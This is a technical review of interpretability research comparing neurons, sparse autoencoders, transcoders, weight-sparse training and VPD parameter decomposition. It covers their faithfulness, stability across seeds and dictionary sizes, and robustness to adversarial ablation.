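Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. When Arora and colleagues ranked the units by integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. Integrated gradients is a standard method that moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other, and averages the gradient of m over those steps.

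Switching to RelP closed the remaining gap, and RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten. It computes gradients as if the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each nonlinearity were constants. For example, Llama's MLPs use the function xσ(x), where σ is the logistic function. At x = −1.28 the output is −0.28 but the slope is almost zero, so an ordinary gradient gives the input almost no credit. RelP treats σ(x) as a constant 0.22, so the slope becomes 0.22 and the input gets credit for the whole −0.28. RelP also halves the gradient wherever two values are multiplied. In 2 × 3 = 6, each factor would otherwise get credit for all 6, and halving gives each 3.

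With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching SAE latents. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units. The SAEs came from one public set with dictionaries eight times as wide as the activations, but tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion. The benchmark did not include transcoders.

Neurons also need no training, and they leave no error term because a circuit containing every neuron would be all the MLPs of the original model. But a circuit with few neurons can still be hard to read. When Arora and colleagues traced the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness. Like cross-layer transcoders, RelP is also limited by taking attention patterns as given.

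### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to study how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found latents for the intermediate step, Texas. Arora and colleagues repeated the study with neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their attribution threshold. Using automatically written descriptions of each neuron, they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

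Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing just one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

This is good evidence that neurons can reveal an intermediate step without a learned dictionary, but it does not show that each neuron has one meaning. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and a neuron in the "say Austin" group has a description about words ending in "un". The groups are easier to understand than their members, but a person had to assemble them. Arora and colleagues say that circuits of this size still have too many neurons to interpret easily, and that the field needs principled ways to group them.

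### What learned dictionaries still add

Transcoders separate some concepts that neurons mix. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who are otherwise sceptical of transcoders, give the best evidence for this. They count a neuron's positive and negative activations as two units and keep only the strongest units at each token. On Gemma 3 4B, neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder latents when the test used only each unit's top activations, but clearly less interpretable when it used examples from the whole range of activations.

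The difference was largest for specific two-word phrases. For 1,500 of them, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether the text that most strongly activated the best-matching unit contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases when the unit was a transcoder latent, but for almost none when it was a neuron. Yet the neurons had scored 0.988 out of 1 as detectors of the same phrases, so a high detection score does not show that a unit represents the concept. In another case, the model used three neurons to translate the Russian word for "red". Each neuron had several meanings, but the transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into latents that responded only to "red".

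Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons can preserve a model's predictions better than a transcoder. They kept only the most active neurons in an MLP and trained a single linear map to correct the output, which gave a lower KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The transcoder reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately, but part of that accuracy evidently had little effect on the predictions. Without the trained correction, the neurons did worse than the transcoder on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had found earlier.

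Some well-known transcoder results may also be results about neurons. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents in three public transcoders that closely matched these neurons, and removing those latents' contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Such latents are common in late layers but rare in early ones. Neurons are therefore a strong default for tracing circuits in later layers. Dictionaries remain more useful for rare concepts and for giving units clean labels.

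### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train a network to be easier to interpret, rather than looking for a better description of an ordinary one. After each training step, they keep only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the others to zero. The share of weights they keep falls gradually during training, from all of them to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few input and output connections has less opportunity to mix concepts. The method also mildly limits activations, leaving about one in four nonzero.

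Sparse activations do not imply sparse weights, because a latent can be active on few tokens and still connect to thousands of others. Many of these connections come from interference, the stray overlaps that make a dictionary's weights hard to interpret. In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says sparse weights have the advantage of guaranteeing sparse connections without this interference.

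Gao and colleagues trained the models to predict Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quote. To extract a circuit, they gave every node an on/off mask. A node is a neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. Nodes that are off stay at their average activation. They adjusted the masks by gradient descent to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left on, using an approximate gradient for the on/off switch. They usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

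At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar overall predictive skill. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type.

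Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an open-bracket signal over the preceding tokens. A nested list with two open brackets in 40 tokens gives an average of 0.05, the same as a flat list with one in 20. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. A correct prediction about new inputs supports an explanation more strongly than a small circuit does. However, the researchers hand-picked the three circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity, and more complex tasks still involved nodes with several roles.

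### The price in capability

Setting more of a model's weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better. Gao and colleagues could not extend this beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they do not expect the method ever to produce a frontier model. In a post, Gao describes having to train new models as a downside that the team accepts for the sake of clean circuits.

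*Sparse Transformer* tests a related design that limits activations instead of weights. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active at a token position contribute to the output. A language model described a sample of neurons and used its descriptions to predict where they were active, with an accuracy of 86.6%. Accuracy was 60.5% for a dense model with the same predictive loss, and guessing gives 50%. Circuits with a median of 12 neurons reproduced single predictions. This design also has a drawback, since it needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model to reach the same loss. Both models were trained only on simple children's stories.

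In the same study, each neuron in a dense MLP trained to imitate the sparse one combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. This supports the case for dictionary learning, since it shows how an ordinary layer can compress many clean units into a few mixed ones.

### Circuits that pruning can invent

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. He then gave the pruning method a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A circuit of about 30 nodes solved it with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

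In some circuits, nodes also changed roles. One node indicated the gender of the first name in the pruned model but not in the original. Drori pruned a model 100 times on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", always with one male and one female name. A model can choose the right pronoun in these sentences by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The original model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it mostly followed the first rule. Many of the pruned circuits followed the second rule and failed when both names had the same gender.

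These results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but acknowledges that averages might have been more faithful. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition suggested letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to remove, as in VPD. The commenter also suspected that circuits of ordinary neurons have the same flaw, but had not checked. RelP should be less prone to it, because it scores neurons individually and does not search for a set that gives the right answer.

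### Reading single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without pruning the model for a particular task. They remove one weight at a time, find where in ordinary text the predictions change most, and have a language model write short rules for when the weight matters. They test each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, which should recover most of the weight's effect, and then only where it doesn't apply, which should recover very little. For example, if removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it recovers 0.008 where the rule applies and 0.001 elsewhere, the rule scores 0.8, the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions.

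On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues reliably passed, as did 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models. The rate was 1.5% in Drori's dense model of the same architecture and 0.4% in a small ordinary language model. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to explain, and this result does not depend on a chosen task. But most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no short explanation that reliably passed.

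### Connecting sparse weights to existing models

Gao and colleagues study a dense model by training a sparse one alongside it and connecting the two with "bridges" before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge translates activations in both directions. During training, they also run mixtures of the two models, with some layers from each, and train the sparse model so that the mixtures' predictions match the dense model's.

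In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both cases were hand-picked and come from a four-layer model.

A bridge also reintroduces a learned dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that it is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. Unlike the latents of an ordinary SAE, these must also take part in a computation with few connections, which is a stricter requirement than reconstruction alone.

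Researchers can also fit sparse weights directly to an existing model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a trained weight matrix as a product of two matrices, W ≈ AB, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries in A and B. They adjust A and B in turn to match W's outputs on a small sample of text. Each unit is a rank-one piece of the matrix, as in SPD, made from one column of A and the matching row of B. But it connects to only a few inputs and outputs, and it needs no second network to predict when it matters.

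Yan and colleagues replaced single MLP matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters. They matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1% of the data, and their circuits needed fewer units and connections to perform equally well on a task. The comparison of connections favours their method because transcoders are not trained to limit connections. In GPT-2 small, a rank-one piece with no zeros has 3,840 connections, with 768 on one side of an MLP matrix and 3,072 on the other.

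The objection to using MLP outputs as units also applies here. In an ordinary model, the coordinates of the residual stream have little special status, and a rotated version of the stream could support almost the same computation with different sparse factors. Training with sparse weights from the start gives those coordinates a special role, which factoring an ordinary model's weights afterwards cannot do.

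## Whether the units depend on dictionary size and training run

Two researchers who apply the same method to the same network may get different units if they use different dictionary sizes or random seeds. An explanation in terms of those units would then partly describe the researchers' choices instead of the network. Some variation is harmless, since a larger dictionary could describe the same features in finer detail. Researchers disagree about whether the differences go beyond added detail, and whether parameter decomposition avoids them.

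### Swapping latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested SAEs against this standard using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

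Their first method, stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the combined dictionary represents the same thing twice, and the latent should replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 they counted a latent as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE.

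An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in the SAE half its size. One of them responded to "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but larger ones could still converge on the correct set of features. Some of the other latents are stronger evidence against convergence, because each closely resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. This suggests that the larger SAE had combined features instead of separating them.

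Training for sparsity favours latents that represent combinations of features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes independently. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with a latent for each of the nine combinations needs only one. The larger dictionary halves L0, the number of active latents, without adding any information.

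To look for latents that combine simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 "meta-latents" and expressed each direction as a sum of about four of them. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

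The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. It is itself an SAE, so its parts may be as arbitrary as the latents it divides. For example, the parts of a latent for the Android operating system included Californian cities. Leask and colleagues found stronger evidence that a large SAE repackages much of what a small one contains. When they replaced the meta-latents with the most similar directions from an ordinary small SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. They conclude that no single dictionary size is right, and they advise choosing the size to suit the task.

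### Larger dictionaries absorb more

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) reported the "begins with S" latent that did not fire on "short". They isolated the cause in a toy model with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. They then made one feature occur only when another did, while keeping its overall rate the same. The latent for the more general feature now stayed off whenever the specific feature was present, while the latents for the other two features remained correct.

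They measured how often this happens with first letters in real models. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to detect a token's first letter from the model's activations, then looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the SAE's latents for that letter. Such a token counts as absorbed if one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling answer and points partly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

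Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider or sparser SAEs. A researcher who chooses a larger dictionary to capture more features may therefore get less reliable detectors for general features. The true rate is probably higher than reported, because the measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has moved the letter information to another position.

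### Why training can settle on the wrong dictionary

A mathematical analysis offers a reason why the units change in these experiments. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) treats SAEs, transcoders and related methods as one optimisation problem. It shows that even if activations really are sparse sums of feature directions, a dictionary with more latents than features can reconstruct every feature perfectly in many ways, and some of these solutions contain none of the true directions.

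Training can also get stuck. In their example, the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only the stronger of two latents may be active. Suppose the first latent responds to both features with a coefficient of 1 and outputs (½, ½), while the second is dead. The squared error is ½ for each feature, although a correct dictionary would have no error. Adjusting only the decoder does not help, because (½, ½) is the best single output for the two features, and adjusting only the encoder does not help, because 1 is the best coefficient for that output. A run that reaches this point keeps a latent that represents both features, while a run from a different start may find the correct dictionary.

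The theory relies on features being so rare that they nearly always occur alone. Real activations combine many features, and a dictionary that reconstructs each one separately may fail on the combinations, so real data could rule out some of the false solutions. The theory also doesn't predict how often training ends in a false solution. Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring as a fix, which ties some latents to known directions. They report that it recovers features much better, but it needs reliable directions to start from.

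### Dictionaries nested inside one another

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the loss so that a large dictionary has to contain good smaller ones. It adds up the reconstruction errors at several sizes:

$$\sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. On Gemma 2 2B they used five sizes from 2,048 to 65,536.

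The two-feature example of absorption shows why this helps. Let w₁ stand for "begins with S" and w₂ for "is the word *short*", and suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for w₁ but none for w₂. On the word "short", the activation is w₁ + w₂, so that dictionary's squared error is 1 if the w₁ latent is active and 2 if it is not. Turning the latent off still makes the code sparser but now increases the error.

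With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. It explained slightly less of the variance (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues also compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. On almost every measure, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady as they grew, while other designs often got worse. As Bussmann and colleagues argue, much of the damage from larger dictionaries therefore comes from the training loss, and a sparse dictionary can avoid it.

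The protection works only between the nested groups. If the general latent and the specific one both fall between positions 2,049 and 6,144, every nested dictionary includes both or neither, and the incentive for absorption returns. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that nesting does not fully fix the problems of SAEs. A low absorption rate also does not show that two runs would find the same latents.

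### Directions tied to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, studied how SAE directions vary between training runs in image models. They trained TopK SAEs on the model DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed. They then matched directions one to one between runs and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. As a first approximation, they take this to mean that half the concepts recur and half are new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60°.

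An archetypal SAE requires every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. This confines the directions to the region the data occupies. A relaxed version allows small departures from that region. Fel and colleagues report that archetypal SAEs were about as stable as older dictionary-learning methods, and that the relaxed version reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs.

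Stability does not show that the directions are right, since a method that always returned the same wrong dictionary would be perfectly stable. Averages of activations also cannot isolate a feature that never occurs alone. If every activation has the form a + tb, with t between 0 and 1, then every average of them also contains a, and none equals b. The relaxed version can reach b only if b lies close to the data. Fel and colleagues also ran tests based on known image classes and artificial mixtures of images, and they report that archetypal SAEs found more structured concepts in these tests. Because the tests used images, they leave open whether the same holds for language models.

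### The number of parts that VPD uses

Bushnaq and colleagues claim that VPD avoids feature splitting in principle and in practice. They tested this in practice by decomposing their small language model with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the original number of subcomponents, or from about 19,000 to 156,000. In all four runs, between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed alive, meaning active at least once per million tokens. (The earlier count of 9,972 uses a different cutoff.) Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. By contrast, for transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, the number alive grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

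That growth could come from new features. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that units write, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the larger one, which suggests that much of the growth came from splitting. When they compared the smallest VPD run with the largest, the figure was 2.7%.

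The second comparison is less favourable to VPD than it looks, because VPD's directions generally had low similarity across runs, and a subcomponent with no match in the other run also counts as one without multiple matches. The roughly constant number of living subcomponents is better evidence against splitting, but the subcomponents may not be the same ones each time.

### VPD and transcoders across random seeds

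Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the units depend on the training run by training VPD and several kinds of transcoder with five seeds each. For every unit in one run, they found the most similar unit in another run and averaged these similarities. Several units may share the same best match, so the results are not directly comparable with those from DINOv2.

| Units compared | Average best similarity |
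|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |

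VPD's score for whole subcomponents is far above the 0.01 for untrained ones, so the runs share some structure. The score is lower than those for single directions partly because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. Two similarities near 0.5 therefore give about 0.25.

Transcoders trained in the usual way, on each layer's output, were much more consistent across seeds than VPD. VPD was slightly more consistent only than transcoders trained, like VPD, on the model's final output. A layer's output is a more detailed target than the final prediction, so it may leave dictionaries less room to differ between seeds. The result also shows why consistency is a poor stand-in for correctness, since the per-layer transcoders belong to the same family whose latents split as the dictionary grew.

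Low similarity between runs can be harmless, because different components can add up to the same matrix. For example, one run might split the two-by-two identity matrix into two rank-one matrices along the coordinate axes, while another splits it into two along the diagonals. Each direction then has a similarity of only 0.71 with its best match, and each rank-one matrix has a similarity of only 0.5. Grouping each run's pair into one component would raise the similarity to 1. In the language model, however, grouping raised it only from 0.28 to 0.32, so either the groups were wrong or most of the difference has another cause.

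Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the seed results matter. They suggest that a network may have a whole space of equally good, mechanistically faithful decompositions, and that faithfulness matters more than consistency between runs. This position is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the idea of a single correct list of parts. It also makes faithfulness harder to test, since researchers could no longer use agreement between runs as a check.

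### Whether splitting is impossible in principle

In theory, redundant copies of a part would distort the output whenever VPD's masks left them in place. This argument rules out copies but allows some finer divisions, such as one subcomponent for each of two perpendicular features. It also assumes that training fully enforces the rule. In practice, VPD balances reconstruction against sparsity using chosen loss weights, and its adversary searches only some of the possible masks.

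The capacity test is encouraging on this point, but it covers one small language model, and Bushnaq and colleagues trained the comparison transcoders themselves. They report the same pattern in every other model they decomposed, including toy models and a smaller language model, across many training settings.

The opposite fault, combining two unrelated computations in one subcomponent, could also explain a flat count. In the theoretical example with 64 circuits in eight rank-one groups, a method that merged each group would find eight parts whether it had room for 64 or 640. The frequency penalty discourages such merging, but mixtures remain, such as the subcomponent for female names that also matters elsewhere. An automatic labeller also found no clear pattern in one subcomponent of the second layer's attention output matrix. Nobody has counted how many of the 6,500 to 7,000 parts are mixtures,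 so the total cannot be used to estimate how many mechanisms the network has.

### Grouping is still a choice

Even if every run found the same subcomponents, researchers would still have to decide which of them belong together. VPD's grouping procedure leaves the constant α free. For two subcomponents that are active equally often, Bushnaq and colleagues derive that merging lowers the description length if

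$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

where k is the number of groups and q is the share of one subcomponent's active positions at which the other is active too. With 1,024 groups, α = 1 merges them when q exceeds 17%, and α = 20 only when it exceeds 80%. The same subcomponents can therefore give quite different components.

*Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an informal and undated comparison by Mayner, examines a different choice, how to measure whether subcomponents are related. Mayner tried ten measures on 20 published decompositions of toy networks and scored the resulting groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. A measure of how strongly subcomponents are active together scored 0.99. A measure based on gradients of the output, which Mayner had predicted would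 win, scored −0.01. The cutoff for counting a subcomponent as active also mattered when activity was treated as yes-or-no. The score was 0.98 at a cutoff of 0.1 but 0.76 at 0.01, the default in VPD's grouping procedure.

These scores used the true number of groups, which nobody knows for a language model. The toy networks also appear to be of the compressed-computation kind, for which the correct answer is disputed. In another set of 27 artificial decompositions, joint activity did no better than chance and the gradient measure scored 0.36, so neither measure is always better.

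Mayner then tested the 67-million-parameter model. The original plan required separate documents for choosing the groups and testing them, but the training text had no document labels, so that test was inconclusive. An amended test split the text by sequence and selected 1,024 groups. Joint activity again outperformed the rival measures, since keeping only some of its groups changed the model's predictions less. This suggests which groups compress the model well, but those groups need not be the network's real parts.

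### A replication that could settle it

Researchers outside the original team could build a network from a known list of circuits, some of which share directions, so that they can count splits and mergers separately. They would run VPD, ordinary transcoders and nested transcoders on this network at several sizes and with several seeds, using the same training loss for all and a grouping rule fixed in advance. They would then repeat the comparison on several language models, including some with far more than 67 million parameters.

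The comparison between runs should also consider what the units do. Two units would match if they matter on the same tokens and if removing either one from the original network changes the output in the same way. If VPD's units matched by this standard, the differences in their directions would be a harmless result of there being many equivalent solutions. If they didn't, the steady count of 6,500 to 7,000 would mean only that VPD divides the network into a similar number of parts each time, even though the parts differ.

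## Whether the decompositions match what the network computes

If a network has many equally good decompositions, as Bushnaq and colleagues suspect, agreement between training runs cannot show that any one of them is right. The evidence has to come from comparing the decomposition with the network. Three requirements are easy to confuse: the decomposition should reproduce the network's output, it should need only a few units on any one input, and removing any combination of the other units should leave the output intact. The lookup table of training data described earlier meets the first two requirements perfectly but fails the third.

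### The loss under each kind of mask

The table below shows the results of replacing all 24 decomposed matrices of the 67-million-parameter model with masked subcomponents, without the residual. Loss is measured on held-out text, and pretraining compute recovered is the share of its original training the model needed to reach that loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Cross-entropy loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
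|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss of 2.72 is the least informative result because it shows only that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original weights, and singular value decomposition would score even lower, at 2.71. Random masks are a harder test, but they leave an unneeded subcomponent at half strength on average. Only the last four rows test a short description, with at most about 205 subcomponents active at a typical position. In those rows, the loss is 0.23 to 0.31 above the original, so the probability of the correct next token is 21% to 27% lower in geometric mean. The short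 description predicts about as well as the model did 8% to 12% of the way through training.

VPD could easily do better on these four rows. Bushnaq and colleagues report that reconstruction becomes almost perfect if the training loss includes masks that keep only the important subcomponents. They leave such masks out because training on them could tune the subcomponents to work under those masks without matching the original computation. A moderate loss under masks left out of training is therefore better evidence that the subcomponents match that computation than a perfect loss achieved by training on the masks.

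They compare these results with an SAE of 16 million latents that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues inserted at one layer of GPT-4. The SAE recovered 10% of the pretraining compute. VPD covers every layer and recovers 8% to 12% under comparable conditions. It recovers 27% with random masks, but that figure isn't comparable because those masks leave the unneeded parts partly on, while an SAE passes on only its active latents.

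The measure also depends on the shape of each model's training curve. The small model's curve is so flat at the end that a rise of 0.01 in the loss corresponds to an 18% reduction in compute. If a model stopped training while its loss was still falling quickly, the same rise would correspond to a much smaller reduction. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well, which is a large assumption for two models so different in size.

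A decomposition can also match the network's output without matching the steps in between. Under random masks, VPD's mean squared error on the model's hidden activations was 0.41, compared with 0.33 for a version trained to match them. The error rose to 0.85 when each subcomponent was scaled by its importance. Bushnaq and colleagues do not aim for zero error, because they think part of each activation is interference that the network does not use. That is plausible, but if they are right, an error in the hidden activations is not enough to show whether the decomposition has missed something.

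### Transcoders under three counts of sparsity

To test accuracy and sparsity together, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs with per-layer transcoders, cross-layer transcoders or VPD's active subcomponents, and measured the rise in cross-entropy loss. The units differ in kind, so they counted them in three ways:

- **Active units per module.** For VPD, a module is one weight matrix.
- **Active units per MLP output.** This count allows for VPD's two matrices per MLP and for cross-layer latents that write to several layers.
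- **Active parameters.** A subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. A per-layer latent has 1,536, half for reading and half for writing. A cross-layer latent in the first layer writes to all four layers, so it also has 3,840.

On all three counts, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder at the same sparsity.

The comparison favours VPD in ways the counts don't show. The counts leave out the computation needed to decide which units are active, which is one dot product per latent for a transcoder and a network of about 540 million parameters for VPD. VPD also trained on about 13 billion tokens, and the transcoders on 500 million. The most important difference is that VPD was trained to preserve the model's final output, which is what the comparison measures, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce the output of each layer.

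Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders on the final output. They had to choose whether to give each transcoder clean inputs, taken from a normal run of the original model, or altered inputs, which include the errors of the transcoders before it. A third option is to replace only one MLP at a time. A transcoder that computed exactly what its MLP computes would do equally well in all three settings. The table shows how much the loss rose. Where it gives a single number, that number is the best result.

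| Method | In the setting used for training | In another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, clean inputs | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 with altered inputs |
| Per-layer transcoders, altered inputs | 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 with clean inputs |
| Per-layer transcoders, one MLP at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four replaced |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD loses its lead when transcoders are tested in the same setting they were trained in. With 16 active latents, transcoders trained and tested on clean inputs raised the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But the transcoders did far worse when the setting changed, while VPD did not. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learn to compensate for one another's errors, or to rely on there being none, instead of computing what each MLP computes.

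That conclusion is convincing for transcoders trained on the final output, but little can be inferred from it about the usual kind, which learns to match each layer separately. VPD's steadiness also comes partly from its training, which masks random subsets of the matrices and so covers conditions like those in all three settings. Transcoders trained on a mixture of settings might be just as steady, but the comparison did not include any.

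The numbers for VPD are also hard to reconcile with the earlier losses. Keeping only the important subcomponents in all 24 matrices raised the loss by 0.23, which is less than the rise here from replacing the MLPs alone. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence.

### When the adversary searches for longer

The third requirement is the one that sets VPD apart, and VPD's results on it are the weakest. In the main test, an adversary looks for a single set of masks that does the most damage across 128 passages of 512 tokens. The damage depends heavily on how many steps the search takes:

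| Adversary's steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Random masks give a divergence of about 0.24. At a divergence of 0.83, the tokens that the original model predicts keep about 44% of their probability, as a geometric mean, and the generated text is still partly coherent. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is much worse than that because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens.

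Training against an adversary helps. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with an otherwise identical run without the adversarial loss, and VPD predicted much better when the masks removed most of each unneeded subcomponent. But the training adversary, which takes only three steps per batch, evidently misses many harmful combinations. They acknowledge that removing some sets of supposedly unneeded subcomponents can drastically change the output, and believe a better search could make the decomposition substantially more robust.

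### How much robustness to ask for

They also argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal, because an unrestricted adversary could exploit the faint noise from circuits that an input does not use. The possible damage grows with the number of subcomponents. If 10,000 unused subcomponents each push a logit up or down by 0.01 at random, the total is typically about 1, but an adversary that keeps only those pushing upward can move the logit by about 50. A fixed limit on worst-case damage would therefore be harder to meet for a larger model, even with an equally good decomposition.

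Bushnaq and colleagues instead propose that a decomposition is robust enough if it withstands the ablations people are likely to perform, on the inputs they care about. Their example is an edit that removes a model's knowledge of biology by masking subcomponents that matter only in biology texts. Such a mask is very unlikely to line up with the random noise on an unrelated text, and if it did, the edited model would misbehave on that text and few others. A systematic fault in the decomposition would be more serious because it could change the output on many texts unrelated to biology.

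The argument against complete robustness is sound, but it does not explain the results after 160 and 320 steps. The adversary had to use the same masks on all 128 passages, which should have kept it from exploiting the noise in a single text, so a divergence of 40 looks more like a systematic fault. This does not prove there is one, because the adversary sets tens of thousands of mask values and might still have fitted them to quirks of those passages.

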